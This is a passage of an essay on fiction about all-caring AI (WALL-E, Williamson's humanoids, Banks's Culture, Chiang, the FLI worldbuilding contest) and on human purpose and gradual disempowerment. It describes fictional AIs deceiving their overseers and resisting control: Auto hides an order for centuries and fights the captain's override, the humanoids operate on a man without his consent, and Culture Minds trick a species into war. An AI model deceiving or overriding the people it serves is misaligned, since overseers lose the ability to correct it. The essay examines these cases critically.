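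A superintelligence would maintain itself much better than Forster's committees maintain the Machine, and it could divide its work among several independent systems. It might still fail, and removing even a small chance that everybody dies is worth a lot of effort. An AI that cared about people would store seeds and tools, write clear instructions, and encourage some communities to practise living without it in case they ever had to. An AI that planned to leave ought to take much the same precautions.

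### *WALL-E*

In Andrew Stanton's film *WALL-E* (2008), a company called Buy n Large has buried the Earth in rubbish. It sends the population away on a five-year cruise while its robots clean up. Seven hundred years later, their descendants are still on board the starship *Axiom*. Hovering chairs carry them everywhere, they drink their meals through straws, and they use screens to talk to people right beside them. They are so heavy and have such weak bones that a man who falls out of his chair can't get up.

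A robot returns from Earth with a living plant, which is supposed to be the signal to go home. Auto, the ship's autopilot, tries to get rid of it. Early in the voyage, when the cleanup seemed to have failed, the head of the company had secretly ordered the autopilots never to return. The captain points out that the order, reasonable at the time, is out of date because a plant is now growing, and Auto answers that this is irrelevant. When Auto promises him that he will survive on the *Axiom*, he shouts that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live. He hauls himself to his feet and switches the autopilot to manual, to the fanfare from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

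The captain is the only human in these three works who beats the machine, and he wins only because Auto has an off switch that a person can reach. We might expect a machine that has kept a secret from every captain for centuries to have disabled the switch or blocked access to it. Underhill rebels against machines without such a weakness, and he loses. So even a writer who makes the machine's care harmful has to limit the machine if the rebel is to win, and the limit on Auto is as convenient for the plot as any on the *Enterprise*'s computer.

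Auto keeps the passengers in space by following an outdated order. A better autopilot would have told the captain about the plant immediately, and the ship would have turned round without a fight. But the passengers would have been just as weak when they reached Earth, because they stay in their chairs out of habit.

### Four complaints against total care

The three works combine four complaints: that the machine has the wrong goal, that it overrides consent, that people lose their abilities, and that life loses its point. Any one of these could be true of a machine without the others, and they would not all apply to an aligned AI.

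The complaint about goals applies to the humanoids and Auto, but by definition not to an aligned AI. That is limited comfort, because Sledge meant well and a sensible committee might approve his rule. But his humanoids and Auto share a mistake that a better design could avoid. They treat the words of an instruction as the final authority, when the words are only evidence of what somebody wanted. An AI that treated them as evidence would notice that the plant had changed the situation, and would wonder why such a frightened man insisted that he was happy.

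As for consent, an aligned AI wouldn't operate on Sledge's brain to make him content. His gratitude afterwards couldn't justify the operation, because the operation produced it. A milder form of this complaint is harder to answer, because most households in Two Rivers are eager for the free trial. Each decides only for itself, but together they put Underhill out of business before any humanoid has forced him to do anything. An aligned AI could slow the change down or ask the town to decide as a whole, but somebody would lose either way. If the town voted to keep the humanoids out, Underhill's customers would be left with his clumsy androids.

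Loss of abilities is a different kind of problem because it requires no force. Nobody on the *Axiom* forbids the passengers to walk. An AI that respected their choices would have to let them sit down, and one that took away the chairs to protect their bones would be reasoning as the humanoids do. Respecting people's consent therefore conflicts with preserving their abilities, and no AI could do both completely. It could warn people early what a lifetime in a chair would do to them and make walking more enjoyable. It could also hold people to limits they had set for themselves, as a friend might hide someone's cigarettes at his request.

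Children are an easier case than adults. At 25 years to a generation, about 28 generations have grown up on the *Axiom* in *WALL-E*, and only the original passengers chose to live there. A robot teaches the ship's toddlers that B is for Buy n Large. Parents don't need a toddler's permission to teach her to walk, and neither would an aligned AI that was helping to raise her. It could make sure each generation learned to manage without it, and let them choose the hover chairs as adults if they still wanted them.

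Some skills can be lost without much harm. Hardly anyone can shoe a horse now, and few of us are worse off. The skills most worth keeping are those people would need if the machines failed, and those they need to tell whether the machines are serving them well. The captain of the *Axiom* barely has the second kind. He learns what the sea and dancing are by asking the ship's computer. Its answers happen to be true, but people who can't check what an AI tells them are safe only as long as it stays honest.

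The hardest complaint for an aligned AI to avoid is that life loses its point. Underhill's young daughter, Gay, was going to be a great musician, but she gives up the violin because the humanoids play so much better. No rule requires her to stop. A kind AI that was good at music would disappoint her just as badly, unless it deceived her by hiding its ability. Still, children have always learned the violin in a world full of better violinists. Whether Gay is right to stop depends on what playing is worth to someone who will never be the best. Philosophers have given several accounts of purpose in a life without necessary work.

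### Why contented people seldom get a story

These nightmares may reflect the needs of fiction more than the nature of machines. Williamson gave some evidence for this when he told McCaffery that fiction nearly always needs conflict, and that most mature fiction sets an individual against society. If a society keeps people content, a writer has to find someone who isn't. Underhill and Kuno are such people, and the captain becomes one after a few minutes of reading about Earth. Williamson also told Truesdale (1976), in *Classic Jack Williamson Interview*, that even the science-fiction writers who saw the most promise in science "don't write unadulterated optimism, if they did it wouldn't sell".

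Williamson wasn't trying to turn readers against technology. In both interviews, he regretted the loss of faith in it since his youth, and he told McCaffery that people would never willingly give up antibiotics or electricity. His story's emotional force came from a bad memory of a crib in Mexico, which is a weak basis for an argument about robots.

All three works also include a fault that complete care doesn't require. The humanoids perform brain surgery, Forster's Machine breaks down, and Auto follows an obsolete order. Without these faults, the machines would feed, cure and entertain the characters, who would live to a great age. That life would appall some readers, but others would want it. The faults appall both groups, so a reader's horror at the end of "With Folded Hands" is weak evidence that being looked after is bad in itself.

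But a danger that writers exaggerate can still be real. Detective novelists write about murder because it makes a good plot, and people do commit murders. We need evidence from outside fiction to decide whether complete care by machines would be dangerous.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without an AI seizing power, which is the danger most warnings about AI describe. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as machines replace people in all three.

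They start by asking why these institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions need people, which we tend not to notice because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Businesses need workers, and the wages they pay create their customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and let them vote. Even a tyrant who doesn't care about his subjects has to keep enough of them alive and cooperative to run the country.

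If machines do the work, the need for human workers disappears. Most income no longer goes to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. A business that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits persuading voters and governments to allow more of it.

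Two Rivers goes through a similar process in about a day. The salesman, the customer and the bank each respond sensibly to a better product, and the police accept some free help. The humanoids hardly need their Prime Directive until the town depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change in the same way, because machines can offer limitless patience and affection, which people find hard to get from one another. Forster's Vashti prefers her screen to a visit from her son for much the same reason.

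They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing their art than ever but little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to get necessities. The *Axiom*'s passengers are relatively disempowered. Forster's characters end up without air, but because of a breakdown, not because anyone outbid them.

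Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. Two rival companies' AIs could each serve their own company faithfully while the competition between them pushed people aside. But this kind of alignment is narrower than the benevolence in the redundancy argument. An AI that wanted what was good for people in general would see the process coming, warn them and refuse to lobby against them, and it could help governments agree on limits. The argument is strongest against a world of many AIs, each loyal to its owner, and weaker against the Culture. Even in the Culture, though, people have no power of their own to fall back on if the Minds stop caring about them.

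*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt. People without wages stop buying things, and many of them would vote for drastic measures or riot. Chip factories and power stations work badly in a collapsing country, so the process might stall long before machines had replaced everybody, though the collapse would also be a bad outcome.

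*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats disempowerment as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable and widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. No single AI causes the harm, so much of the remedy would have to come later in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would do a great deal to prevent absolute disempowerment. It wouldn't prevent relative disempowerment, because people can have everything they need and still have no say, like the passengers in *WALL-E*, whose needs the *Axiom* has met for seven hundred years.

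Oil-rich countries roughly show what happens when a government doesn't depend on its people's work. Saudi Arabia gets most of its revenue from oil and doesn't tax its citizens' wages. It spends generously on its citizens but doesn't let them elect a national government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it also still taxes its citizens heavily. Two countries are weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that people may keep their power if they secure it before the government's revenue stops depending on their work.

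An aligned AI that took this seriously would want people to keep some decisions even when it could decide better, especially the decision to overrule or replace it. This would guard against its own mistakes and people's ambitions. Auto's switch is convenient for Stanton's plot, but a good autopilot would insist on having one within reach of the captain's chair.

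## Stories that leave the AI powerful and change what is at stake

A writer can also accept all seven premises of the redundancy argument and tell a story in which no human decides the outcome. The AI handles whatever it can do better than people, so the story has to be about something else. Some writers make the AIs the main characters. Others write about love, grief or art, which a superintelligence can't easily settle on anyone's behalf, or about what it is like to have nothing important left to do.

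### Minds as the main characters

In Banks's *Excession* (1996), a black sphere that resists every attempt to examine it appears in space, and an informal group of Minds takes charge of the Culture's response. The Affront, a cruel and warlike species, want the sphere and steal Culture warships to help them get it. The group asks an enormous, eccentric ship called the *Sleeper Service* for help, and it agrees on the condition that a man named Byr Genar-Hofoen come aboard and meet Dajeil, the lover he was unfaithful to, who has lived in retreat on the ship for forty years. The *Sleeper Service* then sends out a huge fleet of its own to stop the Affront. Minds in the group turn out to have tricked the Affront into the attack because they wanted an excuse for a war that would end the Affront's cruelty.

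Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, treats the machines as the novel's protagonists. She quotes the critic David Pattie, who calls the humans "subsidiary to the main plot which is played out over their heads". She finds the love affair bland compared with the Minds' intrigues, and thinks that Ulver Seich, a newly recruited human agent, has no bearing on the plot. Many of the people aboard the *Sleeper Service* play even less of a part, because they are in suspended animation and the ship has posed them, with their permission, as figures in famous paintings and battle scenes.

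Dajeil and Genar-Hofoen still decide what happens between them. The *Sleeper Service* allowed their affair to begin and blames itself for how it ended. The ship talks to people through a humanlike body called an avatar. When Dajeil says she doesn't want to see Genar-Hofoen, the avatar protests, "But I brought him all this way!" and sits hugging its knees. The two eventually talk, but they don't stay together.

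A Mind could presumably have looked inside both their heads, worked out what would reconcile them and arranged it. The *Sleeper Service* doesn't, because the Culture regards thoughts and memories as almost the only private property there is. One ship, the *Grey Area*, does read people's minds, and the other Minds shun it and have given it an obscene nickname. A love story in a world run by AI depends on a rule like this, because otherwise the AI could decide the outcome of the affair as easily as that of the war. This noninterference code is believable, since we could expect an aligned AI not to read people's minds without their permission.

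*Excession* keeps a surprising amount of suspense for a story about benevolent superintelligences, because the Minds keep secrets from one another and disagree about whether it is right to start a war to stop cruelty. The sphere is also far beyond them, which puts them in the position humans usually occupy, waiting for something cleverer to decide. It leaves as abruptly as it came, apparently having judged the local civilisations unready for what it had to offer.

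Making the Minds protagonists brings back the difficulty of writing a mind cleverer than one's own. Banks handles it mostly by making them quick and giving them human feelings. As Fetlińska notes, one drone takes 1,853 milliseconds to check all its systems, scan its surroundings and reflect on its predicament. The passage fills about three pages, which a reader might finish in four minutes, so the drone thinks roughly 130 times faster than we read. That is far short of the millionfold speed of Vinge's imaginary prisoner. The Minds themselves feel fear and wounded pride, choose silly names and gossip about their passengers' careers and love affairs. Fetlińska argues that the Minds respect and look after people because they share these traits. The traits also make the Minds possible to write, so we should be careful about taking them as a prediction.

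### Grief and music on an Orbital

*Look to Windward* (2000) takes place mainly on Masaq', an Orbital with some fifty billion inhabitants. A Mind called Hub runs it and can deal with almost any emergency. Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the Chelgrian civil war, arrives under the pretext of persuading an exiled composer, Ziller, to come home, but his real mission is to destroy Hub and kill billions of people so that the Chelgrian war dead can enter heaven.

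For most of the book, Banks lets the plot against the Orbital read like a thriller. Far away, a Culture scholar named Uagen Zlepe discovers the plot and dies trying to deliver a warning. In an ordinary thriller, his journey would have saved the Orbital. But Hub, the superintelligence that runs it, has known about the plot for some time, and the attack would have failed whatever Quilan or Zlepe did. This makes Zlepe's death one of the bleakest illustrations of redundancy in Banks's work.

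The Orbital was never in real danger, but Quilan is truly grieving. He agreed to the mission largely because he no longer wants to live without his wife. The Culture's doctors could probably dull the pain, but they can't bring her back, and he might reasonably not want to miss her less. Hub is grieving too. As a warship in the Idiran war, it lost its twin and destroyed habitats with people aboard who had refused to leave. Eight hundred years later, the light of two stars destroyed in that war is reaching Masaq', and Ziller has written a symphony for the occasion. Afterwards, Hub and Quilan choose to die together. The choice matters enormously to them, but it hardly affects the Orbital's safety because another Mind takes over.

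Ziller decides whether to go home, whether to meet Quilan and what to write. He asks Hub's avatar whether Hub could compose a symphony as good as one of his, and the avatar admits it could. When he asks why he should bother, the avatar describes climbers who struggle for days to reach a summit and find people picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted more than the view.

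Hub could also give everybody a flawless recording of the concert, but people still want to be there. An AI can abolish most kinds of scarcity, but seats remain scarce because the arena can't hold fifty billion people. People trade favours for tickets so eagerly that they practically reinvent money.

Norman suggests in *The Culture of 'The Culture'* that art has become part of everyday life in the Culture, while many of the series' distinct works of art come from its margins. Ziller fits this, since he grew up under a caste system he hates. So even in a novel set mostly inside the Culture, Banks gives the two largest roles to foreigners with unhappy pasts, and the private troubles come from outside it.

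### Scientists with nothing left to discover

Chiang (2000) makes human irrelevance the subject of "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a journal that hasn't received a report of original research for 25 years. The superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose gene therapy for them before birth, rather than AIs. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which sends knowledge from brain to brain and doesn't work on ordinary people. Human journals print translations of the findings, but these puzzle even the most brilliant readers.

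Some human scientists have given up. The rest interpret metahuman work in three ways. They decipher the translated papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of some ten-year-old publications on tissue matching. They take apart metahuman devices to learn the physics behind them. And they observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a giant collider under the Gobi Desert that emits a puzzling pattern of neutrinos. Their portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman invention, and they don't fully understand how it works.

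The editorial argues that this research is worth doing. Critics compare it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europeans. The editor replies that the comparison would be fairer if humans were competing with metahumans, but that there is plenty for everyone and nobody is in danger of extinction. Human researchers might also notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would let an adult gradually upgrade to a metahuman mind. It "might not even occur to metahumans" to look for one. The existing therapy can't do this because it has to begin before an embryo's brain starts to form.

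This argument works only if the metahumans aren't paying attention to ordinary people. They are clever enough to find such a treatment if one is possible, and if they cared about ordinary people, they would have asked what those people wanted. A benevolent superintelligence would therefore take away the editor's best reason for human research. The editor's other reason, that science is a vital part of human culture, would survive, because people may want to understand the world even if somebody else already does.

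The story has no named characters and no suspense in the usual sense. Its tension comes from the editor's brave tone, which grows less confident with each paragraph. The scientists choose what to study, but nothing outside their own field depends on it. Parents face the hardest decision. They can let a metahuman child join metahuman culture and watch the child become incomprehensible to them, or they can keep the child out and inflict something like solitary confinement. Almost nobody chooses the therapy any more. A novelist could write a book about one such family without putting any character's life at risk.

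### Taste and the market

Outside adventure fiction, heroes often don't decide great events. Jane Austen's *Persuasion* (1817) is set just after Britain has fought Napoleon, and its heroine, Anne Elliot, has no effect on the war or the peace. Readers want to know whether she will marry the naval officer she turned down eight years earlier. They could care just as much about that if a Mind ran the country.

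A Mind would have removed some of the obstacles, though. Austen's Anne turned the officer down because her family and a trusted friend thought him too poor, and he became acceptable after he grew rich by capturing enemy ships. The Culture has no money and seldom any wars, so the couple would have married at once and the novel would have had no plot. Poverty, illness, inheritance and disapproving relatives with power over the young have supplied domestic fiction with plots for centuries, and a benevolent superintelligence would get rid of most of them. Infidelity, jealousy, pride and bereavement would remain, and these are the troubles Banks gives Dajeil and Quilan.

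Banks told io9 that he could have written a novel about relationships on an Orbital if he had been "adept at and interested in" that kind of writing. He described such a novel as "more like soap opera than space opera".

Banks was surely being modest when he doubted his ability. Norman counts thirteen works of science fiction that he published as Iain M. Banks and fifteen mainstream ones that he published as Iain Banks. His publisher suggested using two names, which told readers which kind of book to expect. *Transition* (2009) came out as mainstream fiction in Britain and as science fiction in the United States, so the distinction was partly about where bookshops would shelve a book.

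Banks could write about people who don't decide the fate of worlds, and the public bought such books. But he didn't want to write one about the Culture, and perhaps he wasn't confident that its fans would want it. *Excession* won him the British Science Fiction Association's award, which suggests that those fans would accept a story without a decisive human if it still had warships. Certain genres require a human hero who settles everything, and writers keep to that requirement because they and their readers enjoy it.

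### Aligned futures written to order

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, offered prizes for imagining a good future with AI. It complained that the futures shown in the media were overwhelmingly dystopian. The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries, who competed for up to $100,000 in prizes (Future of Life Institute, *Worldbuilding competition*). The same year, the institute helped launch a contest for television scripts set in hopeful futures (Jones 2022, *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*). By 2024 it was also running a contest for creative work about the risks of AI (*Superintelligence Imagined*, 2024).

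The worldbuilding rules set each story world in 2045, when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area, had existed for at least five years. There had been no major war or catastrophe, and the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance. Each team wrote a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and a piece of art, music or video. They also answered fourteen questions listed in the Future of Life Institute's announcement. Most concern how the world kept AI safe, avoided an arms race, governed itself and shared its wealth, and only the last is about how people find fulfilment.

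The stories about ordinary days had to show what was left for people to do. *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (Wood, 2022) begins with a boy stuck on a mathematics problem. His AI tutor could presumably solve it at once, but it asks which approaches he doesn't want to try, and a few minutes later he is making progress. The stakes are small, and the AI's restraint makes sense because the boy is there to learn.

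*FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarises an entry by seven Cambridge researchers that shared second place in the contest. It is set in a world under a single AI called Core Central, whose main computer lies under Antarctica. Lesser "Cores" run the continents and regions, and humanlike avatars work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. People are becoming free of the need to work, and many study or take up hobbies. Some have a more serious job as Alignment Corroboration Officers, who check that Core Central considers the values of many cultures.

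Those officers are in a weak position, even though they sound like the people who matter most in this world. Their organisation is the first social institution that an AI created, so the system set up its own inspectors. Some of the officers are avatars, which receive instructions from the system they are checking. The timeline ends with the world's countries about to vote on merging into one. John Burden, one of the team, told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that some of Core Central's actions might be unpopular at first but nudge society towards a longer view. If Core Central has been nudging the voters for years, it is hard to say how much of the decision is theirs.

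Burden also explained why there is only one such AI. Two AIs that both wanted to help people might differ slightly about how, and humanity could be caught in a power struggle over who could help it best. Much the same kind of conflict makes Banks's *Excession* exciting, but these worldbuilders took care to prevent it.

Other finalists left people in charge by keeping AI weaker or farther away. Wagner describes his own entry in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In it, governments use prediction markets and AI research tools to make wiser decisions, then cooperate on building superintelligence safely. In another finalist's world, narrower AI transforms everything while AGI stays out of daily life. Its author told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

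Readers of the announcement had already made related complaints. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so found it implausible that the world would still look familiar after five. An organiser replied that the contest deliberately changed one thing at a time and was aiming for a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", which openly set a ceiling on the AI's capability. Another reader worried that contestants would reach a happy ending by assuming that the technical problems were easy, like planning for COVID in January 2020 by imagining a milder virus. The entries are therefore better evidence of what people would like to do in a good future than of what an AI would leave for them to do.

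Mako Yass, a New Zealander who had studied logic and computing, entered the contest partly because people said the rules were impossible to satisfy. He won first prize with "To Light", which does include superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) describes the story's dove-shaped drones, which hand out a free pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. In this world, wealth is almost perfectly equal, and anyone can move their mind into a stronger form and live indefinitely. Some people build vast structures around the sun, where they practise obscure arts in search of a more perfect peace.

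In "To Light", people make their most important decisions before the AI takes over. Researchers learn to read what an AI really expects to happen, and finding that a new system expects human extinction could frighten the world into building a safe one together. Once they succeed, the biggest remaining problem is that a few people will die because they refuse a pill. Yass said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview that a good future must have room for these people, though everyone else keeps trying to change their minds. The AI could presumably slip the drug into their water, but it respects their refusal. Yass put them at the centre of the story because that was where the world still had problems. He then wondered whether he should have, since readers couldn't tell how few they were.

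Yass found it hard to think of an outcome that everybody would accept. His solution was that an AI with people's interests at heart, once given control, "hands the control right back". By the end, the AI has merged with what humanity has become, so nobody can say which of them is in charge. Some inhabitants begin to suspect that they are living in a simulation that somebody is running to work out a problem, and that it will stop when they have made peace. In an appendix, Yass confirms that they were right, because he had finished the story and stopped thinking about them.

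## Whether people would need to matter in a world run by AI

Writers keep humans relevant because most plots depend on it. If people also need to matter in real life, a story that gives its hero a decisive job may be right that people have to matter in a good future, even when the plot device that creates the job is far-fetched.

A person can matter in several ways. She might decide what happens to the world, as Ethan Hunt does. She might decide only how her own life goes, as Anne Elliot does in *Persuasion* when she agrees to marry a naval officer. Or she might matter to particular people, as Anne matters to the officer, who has loved nobody else in eight years.

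A thriller needs somebody who decides what happens to the world, but almost nobody alive has ever done so. Statisticians estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If a good life depended on deciding great events, hardly anyone would have had one. But people do decide such events together, as voters did in that election, and a superintelligence could take away that collective power too.

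### The argument from Narnia

Yudkowsky thinks people need more than comfort and freedom. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he writes that Banks set the standard for anyone describing a utopia, but that the main thing wrong with the Culture is the Minds. He starts from a passage in *Consider Phlebas* where the narrator says the Culture can satisfy every desire of its people from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless", and that only its good works in other civilisations justify their easy lives.

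He uses the comparison with Aslan to show the problem in its simplest form. He thinks the plot of Narnia would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out and let the children lead the army.

The argument about the Culture starts from the claim that people with human emotions "need to be needed". The Culture's superintelligences, the Minds, don't need them, because a Mind can do any useful job better and faster. The Minds can't fix this by giving people roles for a sense of purpose, because the work would get done anyway. The conclusion is that a civilisation with both humans and superintelligences must either keep the superintelligences out of human activities or give the humans different emotions.

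Yudkowsky doesn't think good works could justify the Culture even if humans did them all. A civilisation that lived for rescues would have no reason to go on after the last one. Either the Culture's way of life is good enough to need no excuse, or it should change. This is convincing, but it weakens his argument a little. If a life can be good without being useful to anybody, the need to be needed is an emotional one, like the need for company, and people whom nobody needs aren't failing in a duty.

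People could have superintelligence without sharing the playing field with superior minds. Yudkowsky wants people to become smarter gradually, at a pace that suits them, until they grow into something like Minds and decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to make. Meanwhile, the superintelligence that looks after them should have no consciousness, so that it isn't a person and can't replace them as the main character. New people could start out as Minds, or have emotions that let them live contentedly beneath greater beings.

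However, removing the machine's consciousness doesn't by itself give people anything to do. The redundancy argument applies equally to a machine that feels nothing, since it would still defuse the bomb. People would have more to do if the machine left most decisions to them, as Yudkowsky recommends in "Free to Optimize", and a conscious machine could do that too.

One reader of the essay also pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and could then make everybody else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence might separate such people from everyone else or make time pass more slowly for them. Another reader replied that a society of people living at different speeds would split apart, and that the slower ones would still know that somebody was always ahead of them.

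Yudkowsky also asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without Minds overshadowing them. That may not be possible. One reader argued that people who seek glory have repeatedly destroyed human civilisations, and that only something like the Minds could stop them from destroying the Culture.

The economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was listing his own wishes, which differ from most people's, without arguing for them. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could argue about fun except by describing a situation that brings out the preference. His descriptions did so for only some readers. One had never expected to be a main character and would welcome the Minds for the sake of variety. Another said that people with a broken tap call a plumber without contemplating their self-reliance. Someone who hadn't read the novels told Yudkowsky to go and live where people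 needed him, but "please send me to the Culture".

The need to be a main character varies from person to person, and it is hard to satisfy for everyone who has it because a story can't have eight billion main characters. One reader proposed that a superintelligence create new people who care little about status, so that everyone now alive could stand out among them. It would stage adventures in simulated worlds and give each hero real companions, with temperaments that kept them from resenting how they came to exist when they found out. Each hero would have a devoted audience, but only because the superintelligence had created people to provide one.

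Yudkowsky is more persuasive when he writes about humanity as a whole. People could choose their future together, for example by voting, without any of them being the hero. An aligned AI would have good reason to let them, if only because it might be wrong about what they wanted.

### Pets, hobbies and good works

Banks agreed that people hate to feel useless, but he thought a good society could manage the feeling. He considered balancing people's freedom against their need to contribute one of the most important tasks in setting up a contented civilisation. For example, some factories in the Culture need intelligent supervision, and the Culture can adjust the amount to match how much people want to do. Yudkowsky would call this an invented role, but nobody is fooling the supervisors. They presumably do the work because they enjoy it, knowing that a machine could take over.

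Banks writes that in the Culture's AIs, the desire to experience things largely replaces the need to feel useful. The Culture therefore already uses Yudkowsky's remedy of changing the emotions, but for the Minds, who have plenty to do, and not for the humans.

The Culture can also tell whether its people are unhappy. Most of them have glands that release drugs into the blood on command, and anyone may stay drugged all day. Banks argues that if most people chose to, the society would know that something was badly wrong with ordinary life and would try to make it more appealing. Williamson's humanoids have no such check because their patients hide their unhappiness.

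The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, doubts that hobbies are enough. People complain about work, he writes, but most of them find their main source of meaning there. A hobby is optional, and for Heath it doesn't matter because anyone can drop it without changing anything. The Culture's citizens can also change their sex, looks, skills and moods at will, so they have no fixed facts about themselves to guide their choices. Heath thinks people in free societies usually deal with this either by returning to a traditional identity, such as a religion, or by treating freedom itself as a cause and spreading it to others, as the Culture does through Contact.

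On this reading, Contact gives the Culture's citizens a purpose while turning other civilisations into copies of the Culture. Heath compares it to *Star Trek*'s Borg, who absorb everyone they meet by force and may well believe they are only helping. He also uses this reading to explain why the pleasure-loving Culture fought the Idirans to the end when everyone expected it to give up. Defeat, he argues, would have destroyed the belief that gave its citizens' lives a purpose.

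This is a good explanation of the war, but the argument about hobbies goes too far. Whether an activity is optional has little to do with whether anyone would miss the person doing it. A man who sings bass in an amateur choir can stop whenever he likes without affecting the economy, but if he is the only bass, the choir will have to cancel its concert. A supermarket can replace a cashier within a week. Contact also does little for most citizens, who don't work for it and can only take pride in it, as people at home take pride in their country's foreign aid.

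Some readers go further than Heath and regard the Culture as a dystopia in which the Minds keep humans as pets. They argue that thirty trillion people should include vast numbers of fanatics and bullies, any of whom could use the Culture's technology to raise an army of clones. Yet such people almost never appear in the novels, and when Special Circumstances needs a ruthless man, it hires Zakalwe from outside. These readers conclude that the Minds have bred or taught people to be docile. The critic Alan Jacobs, in "The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks" (*The New Atlantis*, 2009), points to the Culture's language, Marain, which Minds designed to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality changes when he spends his days speaking the empire's language instead of Marain.

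Banks used the word "pets", but only for people aboard starships. It doesn't fit the Culture's citizens very well, because they can vote, move to another civilisation or tell the Minds to stop listening. Those freedoms would be worth less if the Minds had arranged for people to want nothing inconvenient. Every child gets a language and a temperament from somebody else, though, so whether such shaping is objectionable depends on which desires the Minds removed. Few people would miss a taste for cruelty, but if the Minds had removed people's wish to overrule them, they would be behaving like owners. Banks writes that megalomaniacs still turn up in the Culture and that complicated games usually keep them busy, so the Minds apparently direct ambition into harmless pursuits instead of breeding it out.

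Jacobs thinks the Culture's people need struggle more than Banks wants to admit. He argues that if everyone is nice and can have whatever they want immediately, nobody can tell stories about them, and he doubts that they would be "people in any sense recognizable to us". He concludes that a utopia with no struggles inside it will always have to look for them outside. His own examples suggest otherwise. Gurgeh cares so much about winning that he cheats, and he spends much of the novel wanting a woman who doesn't want him. Neither problem requires an enemy or a starving planet outside the Culture, and a Mind couldn't solve either one without rigging the game or manipulating the woman's feelings.

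### When every need is met

Heath compares life in the Culture to the life another philosopher, Bernard Suits, imagined in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings all summer, and when winter comes the hardworking ants refuse to feed him. Suits makes the Grasshopper a philosopher who defends idleness to his disciples. He tells them that people work only for the sake of something else, so there must be something worth doing for its own sake. He also points out that technology may one day abolish winter.

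For Suits, playing games is what remains worth doing. Kontos (1981), in *Homo Ludens*, quotes Suits's short definition of a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the longer version, a player tries to bring about a state of affairs under rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* gives the example of a basketball team with a ladder, which could drop the ball through the hoop as often as it liked but wouldn't be playing basketball.

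In Suits's Utopia, machines do all the work, and people have no unsolved personal problems either. This seems to leave them with nothing to do, since they have no one to govern, no wrongs to put right and no truths to discover, and artists have no frustration or tragedy to portray. The Grasshopper then imagines a man who is bored after ten years of travelling and lying in the sun. He wants to build houses, though everyone already has one. Another man wants to do science, though the computers hold all the answers. Both may go ahead, but the builder is now like a golfer, and the scientist is like someone who does today's crossword without waiting for tomorrow's solution. Once people are striving again, they can win, lose, admire one another and make friends, and artists have a subject.

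One of the disciples, Skepticus, mentions Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. The Grasshopper replies that Alexander could have given everything back and started again, as chess players set up the pieces for another game. Because he didn't, the Grasshopper thinks he cared more about having the empire than about conquering it. Games can provide effort, choice and company, but they wouldn't satisfy someone like Alexander, who wants the fate of nations to depend on him.

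Suits doubted that games would satisfy most other people either. When Skepticus objects that not everyone likes games, the Grasshopper has a vision of the end of Utopia. Its citizens decide that lives of games are scarcely worth living, and they bring down the automatic economy until people have to build houses again. The Grasshopper concludes that most people will find life worthless "if they cannot believe that they are doing something useful".

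He may be right about how people would feel, but wrecking the machines would be a selfish way to feel better. If everyone in a town needs the builder, some families there are homeless. A surgeon can enjoy saving lives without wishing for more car crashes. So even a strong need to be needed wouldn't justify keeping other people deprived. Kontos instead complains that Suits tends to forget that not everything people freely choose gives their lives meaning.

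The philosophers Erspamer and Ridge found a more technical problem, which they say had gone unnoticed for 43 years. Suits says that a method is efficient if it uses as little as possible of some limited resource. Nothing is scarce in his Utopia, so no method there can be inefficient. Since a game needs rules that require inefficient methods, nobody there could play one. The contradiction looks repairable, because even with unlimited timber, the builder would still have only two arms and so many hours in a day, unless the machines altered him.

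### Purpose in a solved world

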